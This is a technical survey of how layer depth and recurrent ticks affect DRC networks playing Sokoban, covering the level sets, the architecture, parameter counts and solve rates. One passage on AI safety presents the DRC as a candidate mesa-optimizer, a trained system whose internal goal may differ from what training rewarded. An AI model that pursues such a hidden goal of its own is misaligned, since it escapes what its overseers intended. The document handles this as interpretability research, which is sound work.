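# How Layer Depth and Recurrent Ticks Affect Deep Repeated ConvLSTM Agents in Sokoban

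## Sokoban, the level sets and the signs of planning

A Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) is a recurrent neural network that DeepMind researchers introduced in 2019 and tested most heavily on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. A DRC(D,N) has D stacked layers and runs the whole stack N times before each move; each run is called a "tick". The network has no built-in rules of the game or procedure for looking ahead, but *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza et al., 2019) found that it behaves much like a program that plans. Later researchers have looked inside networks of this kind for plans. The choice of D and N affects how well the network plays, how much training it needs and perhaps whether it plans at all.

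### The game

Sokoban (Japanese for "warehouse keeper") dates from 1981. The player moves up, down, left or right on a grid of walls and floor and has to get every box onto a target square. Stepping into a box pushes it one square forward, but if a wall or another box is in the way, nothing moves. Most of the difficulty comes from the player being unable to pull boxes, which makes many pushes irreversible.

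Here is a toy level with one box, where `#` marks a wall, `@` the player, `$` the box and `.` the target:

```
#######
#     #
# @$  #
#    .#
#######
```

Five moves solve this level: right, right, up, right, down. But if the player walks around below the box and pushes it up, the level becomes unsolvable, because the box is then against the top wall and the player can't get above it to push it back down. The box can still move left and right, but the target is two rows below. The game doesn't indicate that the level is lost and continues until time runs out. With four boxes, the traps are subtler because a box on its own target can block the way for the others.

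Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the board. This helps explain why planning researchers like the game. But the result applies to boards of unlimited size, so we can infer little from it about how hard any particular small board is.

The DRC studies all use a 10×10 grid whose outer ring is always wall, which leaves an 8×8 playing area. Each level has four boxes, four targets and a limit of 120 steps. The scoring comes from *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Weber, Racanière et al., 2017). Random moves almost never solve a level, so an agent rewarded only for success would have almost nothing to learn from. The agent therefore also gets +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off and a small penalty for every step, in addition to +10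 for finishing the level. The −1 stops the agent from gaining points by repeatedly pushing the same box on and off a target.

The size of the step penalty differs between studies, and the difference is easy to miss. Weber and colleagues charged 0.1 per step. Guez and colleagues adopted their scheme but listed a charge of 0.01. Among the later studies that looked inside DRC networks, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, went back to 0.1, while Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, kept 0.01. A clean solution earns 14 points before penalties. An agent that wanders about until the time limit pays 12 points under the heavier charge and 1.2 under the lighter one, so the heavier charge gives it a much stronger reason to hurry. The three set-ups differ in other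 ways too:

| | Guez and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues | Bush and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the network sees | Image, 8×8 pixels per square | Image, one pixel per square | Seven numbers per square, outer wall left out |
| Penalty per step | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Time limit in training | 120 steps | Random, 91 to 120 | Random, 115 to 120 |
| Training of the main DRC(3,3) | 1 billion steps | 2 billion steps | 250 million steps |

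### The Boxoban levels

The levels themselves come from one collection, Boxoban, which Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2018) published online as *boxoban levels*. A program makes them, following a recipe from Weber and colleagues. It starts with a solid block of wall and carves out corridors by a random walk that has a 35% chance of picking a new direction at each step. It then scatters the targets and the player, puts a box on every target and plays the game backwards, pulling boxes where a player would push them. A search through these backward moves, up to 300 deep, scores each position it reaches:

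score = (number of switches from one box to another) × (total distance of the boxes from where they began)

The position with the highest score becomes the start of the level. Reversing the pulls gives a list of pushes that solves it, so every level has a solution. The score favours levels in which the player has to move between boxes and push them a long way, although Weber and colleagues acknowledged that it does not guarantee a difficult level.

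The *unfiltered* set contains levels straight from this generator, with 900,000 for training, 100,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. The *medium* set has 450,000 training levels and 50,000 validation levels. The *hard* set has 3,332 levels, none of them for training.

To get the medium levels, Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(1,1), the smallest member of the family, and wiped its memory at every step. It still solved around 95% of the unfiltered levels. They then generated new levels and kept only those that this network failed on all ten attempts. Given its 95% success rate, at most about one new level in twenty could pass this filter. For the hard set, they trained a DRC(3,3) on a mixture of unfiltered and medium levels until it solved about 85%, ran it on a separate batch of medium levels, and kept the first 3,332 that it failed ten times.

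The medium levels are those that a particular DRC(1,1) without memory failed to solve, and the hard levels are those that a particular DRC(3,3) failed to solve. Difficulty is therefore defined by the failures of DRC networks. If another DRC(3,3) scores low on the hard set, this is partly because the filter removed the levels that a network of that design could already solve. For the same reason, comparing a DRC(3,3) with a quite different network on the hard set probably puts the DRC at a disadvantage. The medium set was filtered with a network that had to decide every move from scratch, so computation that builds up over several steps probably helps on many of its levels. This makes the medium set a favourable place to look for benefits from thinking time.

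The level sets also overlap in difficulty. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the unfiltered set contains some difficult levels, because nobody removed them. They also ran A*, a classical search algorithm, to find optimal solutions, which took from a few seconds to 15 minutes of computing per level. The length of the optimal solution gives a second measure of difficulty, alongside the Boxoban labels, that doesn't depend on neural networks.

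### Training without a model

All the DRC agents learn by *model-free* reinforcement learning. The agent has no built-in simulator that predicts the board after a move, and no separate part of the training teaches it to build one. In the *actor-critic* version, the network has two outputs: the actor gives a probability for each possible move, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. Training makes moves more likely when the stretch of play containing them turns out better than the critic estimated, and less likely when it turns out worse. Later rewards count for less. In the set-ups of Taufeeque and colleagues and Bush and colleagues, each further step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.97, so a reward 30 steps away counts for about 40% of its original value. The algorithm, IMPALA, runs many copies of the agent at the same time and sends their experience to one learner, correcting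 for the fact that the copies may have played with slightly outdated weights. The agent is rewarded for putting boxes on targets and finishing quickly, not for planning, but training can strengthen any computation that helps it earn those rewards.

Before 2019, there was good reason to doubt that a network would learn to plan through training alone. Designers had built planning into the strongest game-playing systems by hand. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, searches a tree of future positions using the known rules of the game. Weber and colleagues took a looser approach with their Imagination-Augmented Agent. It trains a separate network to predict the next frame of the game, uses those predictions to simulate a future for each possible move, and passes the simulated futures to the network that picks the action. On Sokoban, this agent solved 85% of levels with simulated futures five steps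 long, and over 90% with fifteen. A standard model-free network stayed below 60% after a billion steps of training, and a larger one reached 70%. Other researchers designed networks whose structure mirrored tree search or another planning algorithm. This work suggested that a puzzle like Sokoban requires a model, or at least a network structured like a planning algorithm.

Guez and colleagues expected that reading to be wrong. They built a large, flexible network from general-purpose parts, convolutions and recurrent memory, and trained it without specifying how it should use them.

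### Three signs of planning

Many definitions of planning require an agent to consult a model of the world, so by those definitions a model-free agent cannot plan, however well it plays. Guez and colleagues asked whether we should deny that a deep network is planning if it has learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. They preferred what they called a "behaviourist approach", setting aside the inner workings and identifying three things that a planning agent ought to be able to do.

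An agent that plans should generalize, because it can work out the right moves for an arrangement of walls and boxes it has never seen. No network can memorize the right move for every arrangement. The test of generalization is the solve rate (the share of levels in which the agent gets every box onto a target in time) on new levels, including levels with more boxes than it saw in training.

An agent that plans should also learn from little data. The rules of a game are usually simpler than a table of good moves, so an agent that learns something like the rules should need fewer examples. Guez and colleagues tested this by training agents on only 1,000 or 10,000 levels instead of the full 900,000 and measuring their performance on a separate test set.

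An agent that plans should also make good use of extra time. One test forced the agent to do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of a level. Researchers now call these *thinking steps*. At each one, the agent receives the same observation and the game ignores the move it picks, but its internal state keeps changing. For a DRC(3,3), five thinking steps mean fifteen additional ticks before the first move. DRC networks solved about 5% more medium levels when given thinking steps.

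The benefit from thinking steps is stronger evidence of planning than generalization or data efficiency. We would hope for both of those from any network whose design suits the problem. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every square, so what it learns about one corner of the board carries over to the others, and enough good local habits might help a lot on new levels without any planning. No new information arrives during thinking steps, so the improvement has to come from further computation on a board that the network has already seen. That computation might still be something other than planning. For instance, it might improve the network's estimate of which squares are dangerous. Bush and colleagues note that mechanisms other than internal planning could produce all of this behaviour in the environments studied, and they treat this as a reason to examine the network's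 internals.

### Plans and search

When a network solves the toy level, an observer who sees only its moves can't tell which of three methods it used. The network may have learned a habit, such as pushing boxes towards the nearest target and away from bare walls, and choose each move afresh. It may hold the box's whole route (right, right, down) in its activations from the first step. Or it may hold both that route and the alternative (down, right, right), rate the alternative lower because it takes seven moves instead of five, and discard it.

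Taufeeque and colleagues define a *plan* as a sequence of future actions. In their terms, a network represents a plan causally if a simple model (a *probe*), such as a logistic regression, can decode the plan from the network's activations, and if editing those activations changes the later actions in the way the probe predicts. The second condition matters because a probe may pick up information that is present in the network but doesn't affect its decisions. A network *searches* if it generates several candidate plans, whole or partial, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value.

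Bush and colleagues use a definition of planning that falls somewhere between the two. An agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. It doesn't need an explicit model of the world, as long as it predicts consequences somehow. This definition requires evaluation, which merely having a plan does not, but it doesn't require the agent to compare rival plans. Some of the apparent disagreement in this literature comes from these differences in definition. Bush and colleagues describe the DRC(3,3) as running something that closely resembles a search. Taufeeque and colleagues agree that it has a causally represented plan but report, with low confidence, that it does not search in their stricter sense.

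This distinction is why AI safety researchers took an interest in Sokoban. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term *mesa-optimizer* for a trained system that pursues a goal through internal search or reasoning, and whose goal may therefore differ from the one its training rewarded. At the time there were no clear examples. A network that learns to plan without having planning built into it is an obvious candidate, and the DRC(3,3), with about 1.3 million parameters, is small enough to analyze in detail. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues argue that it qualifies, and that agentic mesa-optimizers therefore exist. Because Hubinger's original definition requires a search through possible options, they need to show that the network weighs alternative paths and chooses between them, not just that it stores a plan. The 2024 study,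 which shares several authors with the 2025 paper, had failed to find such evidence.

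## How stacked layers and repeated ticks compute

An environment step is one observation followed by one move. Between the two, a DRC's encoder turns the picture of the board into a grid of numbers, its D recurrent layers rework that grid N times, and an output network turns the result into the actor's move probabilities and the critic's estimate. D and N change only the recurrent part, which holds the network's only memory and does most of its computation.

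### From picture to grid

The encoder consists of two convolutions. A convolution slides a small table of weights, the kernel, over a grid and computes a weighted sum of the numbers under it at each position. In Guez and colleagues' original agent, the two convolutions shrink an 80×80-pixel image to a 10×10 grid, with one cell for each square of the board. Each cell holds 32 numbers, called channels, so the result amounts to 32 maps of the board, one per channel.

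In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues retrained these networks with one pixel per square, so the input didn't need shrinking, and they used two 4×4 kernels instead. Their version ("the replication" from here on) is useful here because its description is complete enough to check its parameter counts by hand. It applies no nonlinear function between the two convolutions, so they are equivalent to a single weighted sum over a 7×7 window. Such a sum can add up the walls around a square, but it can't detect a combination such as "a box here and a wall behind it", so the recurrent layers have to do that.

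The encoder runs once per environment step. Its output, written *e* below, then stays fixed through all N ticks.

### Inside one layer

Each recurrent layer is a ConvLSTM. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a standard recurrent unit that keeps a memory and controls what enters and leaves it using "gates", numbers that scale other numbers up or down. The ConvLSTM, introduced in 2015 for short-range rain forecasts, arranges the memory as a grid instead of the ordinary LSTM's flat list and computes the gates by convolution. In a DRC, the grid matches the board, so each square has its own piece of memory.

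A layer keeps two such grids, a cell state *c* and an output *h*, each with 32 channels. When layer d runs at tick n, it first stacks all its inputs into one tall grid, *x*, and then computes:

```
f = σ( Kf * x + bf )            forget gate
i = σ( Ki * x + bi )            input gate
g = tanh( Kg * x + bg )         proposed new content
o = σ( Ko * x + bo )            output gate

c[d,n] = f ⊙ c[d,n−1] + i ⊙ g
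h[d,n] = o ⊙ tanh( c[d,n] )
```

Here `*` is convolution and `⊙` multiplies two grids number by number. Each layer has its own 3×3 kernels (the Ks) and constant biases (the bs), which are set by training. σ squashes any number into the range 0 to 1, and tanh into −1 to 1. Guez and colleagues write a separate convolution for each input and add the results, which is equivalent to one convolution over the stacked inputs.

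Suppose one channel of one square has an old cell value of 0.8, gate values f = 0.9, i = 0.5 and o = 0.5, and proposed content g = −0.4. The new cell value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.52. The output is 0.5 × tanh(0.52), or about 0.24. The network does the same arithmetic at every square and in every channel, with gates that depend on the surrounding 3×3 patch.

The replication differs only in its output gate, which uses tanh instead of σ, so the gate can be negative and flip the sign of the layer's output. The notation also differs in the 2025 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, which analyzes one of the replication's networks and uses i for the proposed content and j for the input gate. The product of the two is the same as above.

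### Wiring the layers together

The input stack *x* has five components. In symbols, the "stack" recurrence is:

```
c[d,n], h[d,n] = ConvLSTM_d( e, h[d−1,n], h[d,n−1], c[d,n−1], p[d,n−1] )

with h[0,n] = h[D,n−1]
```

Layer d receives the encoded observation *e*, the current tick's output from the layer below, its own output from the previous tick, and a pooled summary *p* of that output. The fifth input, which the formula omits, is a fixed channel with ones around the edge and zeros inside. A convolution treats all positions alike, so this channel marks where the board ends. The layer's old cell state enters through the forget gate, not the kernels.

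The "repeat" recurrence runs the whole stack N times. If *s* stands for the c and h grids of all D layers together, *f* for one pass through the stack and *t* for the environment step, then:

```
s(t,0) = s(t−1)
s(t,n) = f( s(t,n−1), e(t) )        for n = 1, …, N
s(t)   = s(t,N)
```

The first line means that each environment step starts with the memory from the end of the previous step. The weights in *f* are the same at every tick.

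A DRC(2,2) makes four layer applications per step, in this order:

1. Layer 1 combines the encoded observation with the outputs that both layers left behind at the previous environment step.
2. Layer 2 combines the encoded observation with layer 1's new output and its own old one.
3. Layer 1 runs again with the same weights, but its inputs now include the results of the first tick.
4. Layer 2 runs again, and its output goes to the output network.

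Each of these applications receives *e* directly. Otherwise, layer 2 would get information about the walls only through layer 1's output, and the memory would have to store a copy of the board along with any intermediate results.

The line h[0,n] = h[D,n−1] is the *top-down connection*. The bottom layer has no layer below it, so it receives the top layer's output from the previous tick. Without this connection, results in a DRC(3,3) could only move up to the next layer or forward to the same layer's next tick, and the longest chain within a step would contain 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 applications. With it, the end of each tick feeds the start of the next, so all nine applications form a single chain. In a DRC(1,9) or a DRC(9,1), the chain within a step is nine long with or without the connection.

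*Pool-and-inject* spreads information across the board faster than small kernels can. After each application of a layer, the network takes the mean and maximum of each channel of *h* over the whole board, passes these 64 numbers through a learned linear map, and feeds the result back to the same layer at the next tick. A strong value anywhere on the board can then affect every square one tick later. The summary doesn't record where the value was, so it can't describe a route by itself.

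The studies implement this mechanism differently. Guez and colleagues map the 64 numbers to 32 and copy those to every square, which takes about 2,000 weights per layer. The replication combines each channel's mean and maximum only with each other, using 64 weights. Bush and colleagues give every square its own learned mixture of the 64 numbers, so the injected signal can differ from square to square. On their 8×8 grid, this takes 2,048 × 64 weights plus 2,048 biases, or 133,120 parameters per layer. All three networks are DRCs, but we can't carry over parameter totals from one study to another.

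Guez and colleagues describe all these extra connections as less essential design choices. Their tests of removing the connections, covered with the solve rates in the next section, support this.

### From memory to move

After the last tick, the output network takes the top layer's *h*. In the replication, it flattens the 10×10×32 grid into 3,200 numbers and connects each one to all 256 hidden units. Those units feed two outputs, the actor and the critic. The actor, or *policy* output, scores the four moves and converts the scores into probabilities. The critic, or *value* output, is a single number. Guez and colleagues also send the encoded observation directly to the output network, bypassing the recurrent layers, and Bush and colleagues join it to *h* before the hidden units.

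During training, the agent draws its move at random according to the probabilities. Bush and colleagues' trained agent always takes the move with the highest score.

Flattening limits the output network to boards of one size, because each of its weights belongs to a particular square. The recurrent layers can process a board of any size because their 3×3 kernels slide across it.

### More layers or more ticks

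Increasing N is like running a loop more times. The network updates the same memory with the same weights, but does so more often before each move. Increasing D is more like adding lines to the body of the loop. Each new layer adds its own *c* and *h* grids and its own kernels, so it can compute something the other layers don't.

A DRC(9,1) and a DRC(1,9) both make nine layer applications per environment step, but they use them differently. The DRC(1,9) rewrites one memory nine times with the same kernels. The DRC(9,1) has nine layers, each with its own kernels and memory, and updates each memory once. Its top layer's result doesn't return to the bottom layer until the next environment step. Each of its layers can also compute something different, while the DRC(1,9) has to use one operation that is useful at every point in the chain, such as "extend every partial route by one square".

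Adding layers or ticks lengthens the chain of layer applications, and the chain's length limits how far results can travel. A 3×3 kernel covers a square and its eight neighbours, so a result computed at one square can influence squares one step away (diagonals included) after one application, and nine steps away after nine. Opposite corners of the 8×8 playing area are seven diagonal steps apart, so a network with nine applications per environment step can send a result from any corner to any other before the agent moves. A DRC(2,2), with four applications per step, needs two environment steps to cover the same distance, and a DRC(1,1), with one, needs seven.

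These figures apply to results that the recurrent layers compute, not to the raw picture. In the replication, the encoder's 7×7 window and the layer's 3×3 kernel combine into a 9×9 window, so the first application already receives a weighted sum of most of the board. The original encoder is narrower, with each of its cells covering 20×20 pixels, or 2.5×2.5 squares. The figures also describe crossing the board rather than tracing a route through it, and walls can force a box or the player along a path much longer than seven squares. In the trained DRC(3,3) they analyzed, Taufeeque and colleagues found kernels that lengthen a planned path one square at a time, so a winding route may need far more than nine applications.

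However, the agent doesn't have to finish planning a long route within one environment step. Its memory carries over to the next step, and in Sokoban very little changes in between, since the player moves one square and perhaps pushes one box. Most of a half-built route is still valid, so a DRC(1,1) can do in nine steps some of what a DRC(1,9) does in one.

When the board doesn't change, as in a thinking step, nine steps of a DRC(1,1) produce exactly the same memory as one step of a DRC(1,9) with the same weights and starting memory. This follows from the repeat recurrence. N sets the amount of computation between moves, not the total that an agent can do. Over an episode of 120 steps, a DRC(1,1) makes 120 layer applications and a DRC(3,3) makes 1,080. But a DRC(1,1) has to choose its first move after a single application, and in Sokoban an early push can make the level unsolvable. In practice,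 a DRC(1,1) and a DRC(1,9) would not learn the same weights, because the DRC(1,1) needs a usable output after every tick, while the DRC(1,9) needs one only after the ninth.

In the 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues tested which part of the memory carries this unfinished work by overwriting different components of a DRC(3,3) with their average values at the first tick of every step. Averaging the cell state *c*, which an LSTM nominally uses for long-term storage, reduced the network's performance by 21%, and averaging the forget gate reduced it by under 3%. When they averaged the output *h*, the network solved no levels. This last result probably overstates how much *h* matters as memory, because overwriting it also disrupts work on the current board. Still, most of the information from earlier steps appears to travel through *h* and the kernels that process it, and the researchers simplified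 their later analysis accordingly.

Training has to work back through the same chain of layer applications. All three groups train on stretches of 20 environment steps and adjust the weights according to how each application affected later outputs within the stretch. The longest chain in a stretch has 20 applications for a DRC(1,1) and 180 for any network with nine applications per step.

### Counting the parameters

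The replication's layer sizes let us work out where the parameters are. A layer's input stack has 32 channels each for the encoded observation, the layer below, the layer's own last output and the pooled summary, plus one for the boundary, or 129 in all. The kernels produce 128 channels: 32 for each of the three gates and 32 for the proposed content. Adding 128 biases and the 64 pooling weights gives:

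parameters per layer = 3 × 3 × 129 × 128 + 128 + 64 = 148,800

The rest of the network is the same for every D and N. The encoder has 17,984 parameters. The connections from 3,200 numbers to 256 hidden units account for 819,456, and the policy and value outputs for another 1,285. Together these make 838,725, so:

total parameters = 838,725 + 148,800 × D

The formula gives 987,525 parameters for D = 1 and 1,285,125 for D = 3. Both match the published totals exactly, which *Trained learned planners* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024) also lists for its released network files. N doesn't appear in the formula, and Guez and colleagues likewise note that a DRC(1,9) has as many parameters as a DRC(1,1).

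About 83% of a DRC(1,1)'s parameters are in the fully connected output part, which is not recurrent, and only 15% are in its ConvLSTM layer. Even in a DRC(3,3), the output part accounts for 64%. Going from one layer to three triples the recurrent parameters but adds only 30% to the total, so comparing only the totals would underestimate the change. The output part's size also seems to be a poor measure of how hard its task is. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it in a trained DRC(3,3) with a simple readout of 135 parameters, which chose the same move as the original 78% of the time on medium levels.

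The count for a single layer is also a slight overestimate. With D = 1, the top layer is also the bottom layer, so the top-down connection gives the layer its own last output, which it already receives. One kernel could do the same work as the two that act on this input, so about a quarter of the layer's weights are redundant.

The parameter counts in the original paper differ from the replication's. Guez and colleagues reported 1,752,456 parameters for the DRC(1,1) and 2,042,376 for the DRC(3,3). For their ResNet, a feedforward network without memory, they reported 52,584,982, compared with 3,068,421 in the replication. When Taufeeque and colleagues asked about the differences, Guez and colleagues confirmed that the replication's networks were of comparable size and that some of the printed figures were typographical errors. The published account of this exchange doesn't identify which ones.

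The two printed DRC figures differ by 289,920, close to the replication's 297,600, so the two studies have similar parameter counts per layer. Their counts for the rest of the network differ by around 760,000. This difference doesn't fit the explanation that the original output network received the encoded observation concatenated with *h*, doubling its inputs. The hidden units alone would then need 1,638,656 parameters, but if each layer has half of 289,920, the printed DRC(1,1) total leaves only 1,607,496 for everything outside the recurrent layer. The replication's figures are safer to use.

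### What each comparison holds fixed

The table applies the replication's layer sizes to the five configurations that Guez and colleagues compared. The parameter totals for DRC(1,1) and DRC(3,3) are the replication's published figures. The others, marked "derived", are calculated from the formula above. Reach is the number of squares information can travel through the 3×3 kernels of the recurrent layers, excluding the encoder and pool-and-inject. Memory is the number of values in all the *c* and *h* grids.

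| | Total parameters | Recurrent parameters | Layer applications per step | Reach per step | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,1) | 987,525 | 148,800 | 1 | 1 | 6,400 |
| DRC(2,2) | 1,136,325 (derived) | 297,600 | 4 | 4 | 12,800 |
| DRC(3,3) | 1,285,125 | 446,400 | 9 | 9 | 19,200 |
| DRC(1,9) | 987,525 (derived) | 148,800 | 9 | 9 | 6,400 |
| DRC(9,1) | 2,177,925 (derived) | 1,339,200 | 9 | 9 | 57,600 |

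The number of layer applications largely determines how much computation a network needs. One application takes about 14.9 million multiplications (148,608 kernel weights at each of 100 squares), while the encoder and output network together take only 2.6 million. A DRC(1,1) needs roughly 17 million multiplications per step, and each of the three networks with nine applications needs roughly 136 million, nearly eight times as many. Guez and colleagues report only about a threefold difference between DRC(1,1) and DRC(3,3), but don't explain how they measured it. They may have meant running time, which doesn't grow in proportion to the number of multiplications.

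The DRC(3,3), DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1) have the same number of layer applications, the same reach and roughly the same amount of computation, but different numbers of parameters. The DRC(9,1) has nine times the recurrent parameters and memory of the DRC(1,9). If it solves more levels, the cause could be the additional weights, the additional memory, or the ability to compute something different at each application. Comparing DRC(1,1) with DRC(3,3), the most common pair in this literature, is even less informative because parameters, memory and computation all increase at once.

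The cleanest comparison in the table is between DRC(1,1) and DRC(1,9), which have the same number of trainable weights and the same amount of memory, and differ only in how many times the layer runs before each move. Depth has no equally clean test, because adding a layer always adds computation if N is fixed, and requires fewer ticks if the total number of layer applications is fixed.

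## Solve rates for different numbers of layers and ticks

### The 2019 comparison

Guez and colleagues trained five versions of the network on the unfiltered levels: DRC(1,1), DRC(2,2), DRC(3,3), DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1). Each learning curve shows the solve rate on test levels, averaged over five independent training runs. The main results come from a billion environment steps of training.

DRC(3,3) made most of its improvement in the first twentieth of its training. It solved 80% of test levels after 20 million steps and 99% after a billion. *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023), which used the same learning curve as a baseline, reports a solve rate of 93% after 50 million steps.

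Guez and colleagues published curves and a verbal summary for the other four versions, but no final scores. Versions with more capacity generally did better. Of the three networks that make nine layer applications per step, DRC(1,9) was the least effective. DRC(9,1) learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) at first but ended at a similar level.

DRC(1,9) and DRC(3,3) both apply a ConvLSTM layer nine times before each move, but DRC(1,9) performs worse, so the number of applications alone can't explain why DRC(3,3) does well. DRC(1,9) has only a third of the recurrent weights and memory, so it may be too small, or it may suffer from having to use the same operation at every stage of its computation.

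The slow start of DRC(9,1) is less surprising. DRC(9,1) has three times as many recurrent weights to train as DRC(3,3). It also uses each set of kernels once per environment step instead of three times, so each kernel has fewer chances per step to affect the outcome and be corrected. This explanation is plausible but untested.

Guez and colleagues also found that DRC(3,3) did better than DRC(1,1) on three other grid games: Boxworld (where the player must collect keys in the right order), a small version of Pac-Man, and a navigation task with obstacles. They didn't report results for the nine-layer or nine-tick versions on these games, so the evidence on how to divide nine applications between layers and ticks comes only from Sokoban.

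### Medium and hard levels

A network that solves 99% of the unfiltered levels has almost no room to improve, so that set is poorly suited to comparing two good networks. Guez and colleagues therefore trained DRC(3,3) and DRC(9,1) directly on the medium levels. DRC(9,1) was again slower at first, but this time it overtook DRC(3,3). After a billion steps, it solved 94% of medium test levels, against 91.5% for DRC(3,3), which is about 30% fewer failures.

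On the harder levels, the nine-layer network with no extra ticks did better than the three-layer network run three times per step, which counts against the view that repeated ticks are essential. However, the nine-layer network could still keep working on a problem from one environment step to the next. It also had more weights and more memory, so the result doesn't show that it would do better if the two networks were equally large.

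The scores depend heavily on which levels the network trains on. In the replication by Taufeeque and colleagues, a DRC(3,3) trained on unfiltered levels solved 70.4% of medium validation levels after a billion steps and 76.6% after two billion. The 2019 network that trained on medium levels scored about 21 points higher after a billion steps. The two studies differ in other ways, but the size of the gap suggests that training on difficult levels affects the solve rate much more than the choice between the two architectures, which differ by 2.5 points.

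Guez and colleagues then tested the DRC(9,1) on the 3,332 levels of the hard set, and it solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes. For comparison, they ran Levin Tree Search, an algorithm that explores sequences of moves using the actual rules of the game and gives priority to moves to which a trained network assigns high probability. With a DRC(1,1) supplying those probabilities, the search solved 94% of the levels in 10 hours. The DRC(9,1) took an average of less than 0.9 seconds per level, and the search took about 11 seconds.

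Besides time, the search has the advantage that it can take back a push that makes the level unsolvable, which the DRC(9,1) can't do. Solving 80% of the set under that restriction is impressive, since a DRC(3,3) had failed each of these levels ten times in a row. But that DRC(3,3) was only partly trained, and Guez and colleagues give no hard-set score for a fully trained one, so we can't tell how much of the 80% comes from having nine layers and how much from longer training on medium levels.

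### Later agents with one layer or nine

Bush and colleagues later trained their own DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1), mainly to look for plans inside them. After 100 million steps on unfiltered levels, the DRC(1,9) solved 84.9% of unseen levels and the DRC(9,1) solved 94.2%. These are the only published solve rates for the pair on that set. The ordering is the same as in 2019, and the single-layer network failed about two and a half times as often. Bush and colleagues describe only one agent of each kind, so the variation between training runs is unknown, but a gap of nine points is probably too large to be due to chance.

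The paper's main agent, a DRC(3,3), solved 97.3% of levels. It trained for 250 million steps, two and a half times as long as the other two agents, so comparing their solve rates doesn't show that three layers and three ticks are best. Stopping training early would lower the solve rate of a DRC(9,1) that learns slowly at first more than it would for most agents.

The nearest thing to a fair comparison comes from the replication, where Taufeeque and colleagues recorded the solve rate at several points in training:

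| Network | Study | Training steps | Unfiltered test levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,9) | Bush and colleagues | 100 million | 84.9% |
| DRC(9,1) | Bush and colleagues | 100 million | 94.2% |
| DRC(3,3) | Taufeeque and colleagues | 100 million | 95.4% |
| DRC(3,3) | Bush and colleagues | 250 million | 97.3% |
| DRC(3,3) | Taufeeque and colleagues | 500 million | 97.9% |
| DRC(3,3) | Taufeeque and colleagues | 1 billion | 99.2% |
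| DRC(3,3) | Taufeeque and colleagues | 2 billion | 99.3% |

At 100 million steps, DRC(3,3) leads DRC(9,1) by just over a point, which is too small a gap to mean much when the results come from two laboratories. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, also differed. Bush and colleagues lowered it to zero during training, and networks usually improve as the updates get smaller. The replication's 100-million figure was measured one-twentieth of the way through a two-billion-step schedule, when the learning rate was still near its maximum, so its DRC(3,3) probably looks a little worse than it would after a complete run of 100 million steps. On the other hand, the replication's figures come from a single run picked for detailed study, not an average over runs.

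Neither complication is big enough to rescue DRC(1,9), which trails by about ten points.

### Removing parts of the network

A DRC differs from a plain recurrent network in other ways besides its layers and ticks. To see which of these other parts matter, Guez and colleagues changed one part of the DRC(3,3) at a time and again measured the solve rate on Sokoban test levels.

They first replaced the ConvLSTM with two simpler memory cells. In the notation of the previous section, these compute:

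```
Gated ConvRNN     h = o ⊙ tanh( K * x + b )

Simple ConvRNN    h = tanh( K * x + b )
```

The gated ConvRNN has no cell state. It keeps the output gate *o* but has no gate that controls what is retained, so any information it retains must pass through the kernels again at every tick. The simple ConvRNN also lacks the output gate. The gated ConvRNN has half as many weights as the ConvLSTM, and the simple ConvRNN has a quarter as many.

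The ConvLSTM scored highest, with the gated ConvRNN very close behind. The simple ConvRNN was unstable, and its results varied widely from run to run. So a DRC seems to need some gating, but not a full LSTM, at least in Sokoban. Guez and colleagues suspected that the gap between the top two might be larger in other games. The near-tie fits a 2025 result from Taufeeque and colleagues, who overwrote parts of a trained DRC(3,3) and found that the output *h* carried most of the information between steps.

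A three-layer gated network performs almost as well as a normal DRC(3,3), despite having half the recurrent weights and, without cell states, half the memory. A shortage of weights and memory therefore seems less convincing as the whole explanation for the failure of DRC(1,9), and the other explanation, that a network benefits from doing different things at different layers, seems more plausible. This isn't conclusive, because DRC(1,9) has even fewer weights and less memory than the gated network.

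Guez and colleagues then removed the extra connections one by one:

- Without pool-and-inject, which spreads a summary of the whole board to every square, the network learned much more slowly in the early stages but converged to the same solve rate.
- Without the top-down connection from the last layer to the first, results varied more between runs and final performance was slightly lower.
- Removing the direct route from the encoder to the output network made little difference. The likely reason is that every ConvLSTM layer already receives the encoded board at every tick.

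Removing the top-down connection cuts the longest chain of applications within a step from nine to five, yet the network performed almost as well. A high solve rate on these levels therefore doesn't require nine sequential applications before every move, although they seem to make good results more reliable.

All of these tests used DRC(3,3), and the parts may matter more in other versions. This is most likely for pool-and-inject, which lets information cross the whole board at once. It should help a DRC(1,1), where information otherwise travels only a short distance before the agent moves, more than a network where information can already cross the board in that time.

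### Reproducing the learning curves

Other groups have had mixed success in reproducing the 2019 results. Chung and his co-authors plotted the original 2019 curve and trained their own DRC(3,3) as baselines for *Thinker*, an agent that learns a model of the game and then learns how to search with it. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the retrained DRC(3,3) as considerably slower to learn, with a lower peak. The difference was modest by 50 million steps. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron et al., 2026) lists the *Thinker* reproduction at 91.3% of unfiltered test levels, compared with 93% in the original curve.

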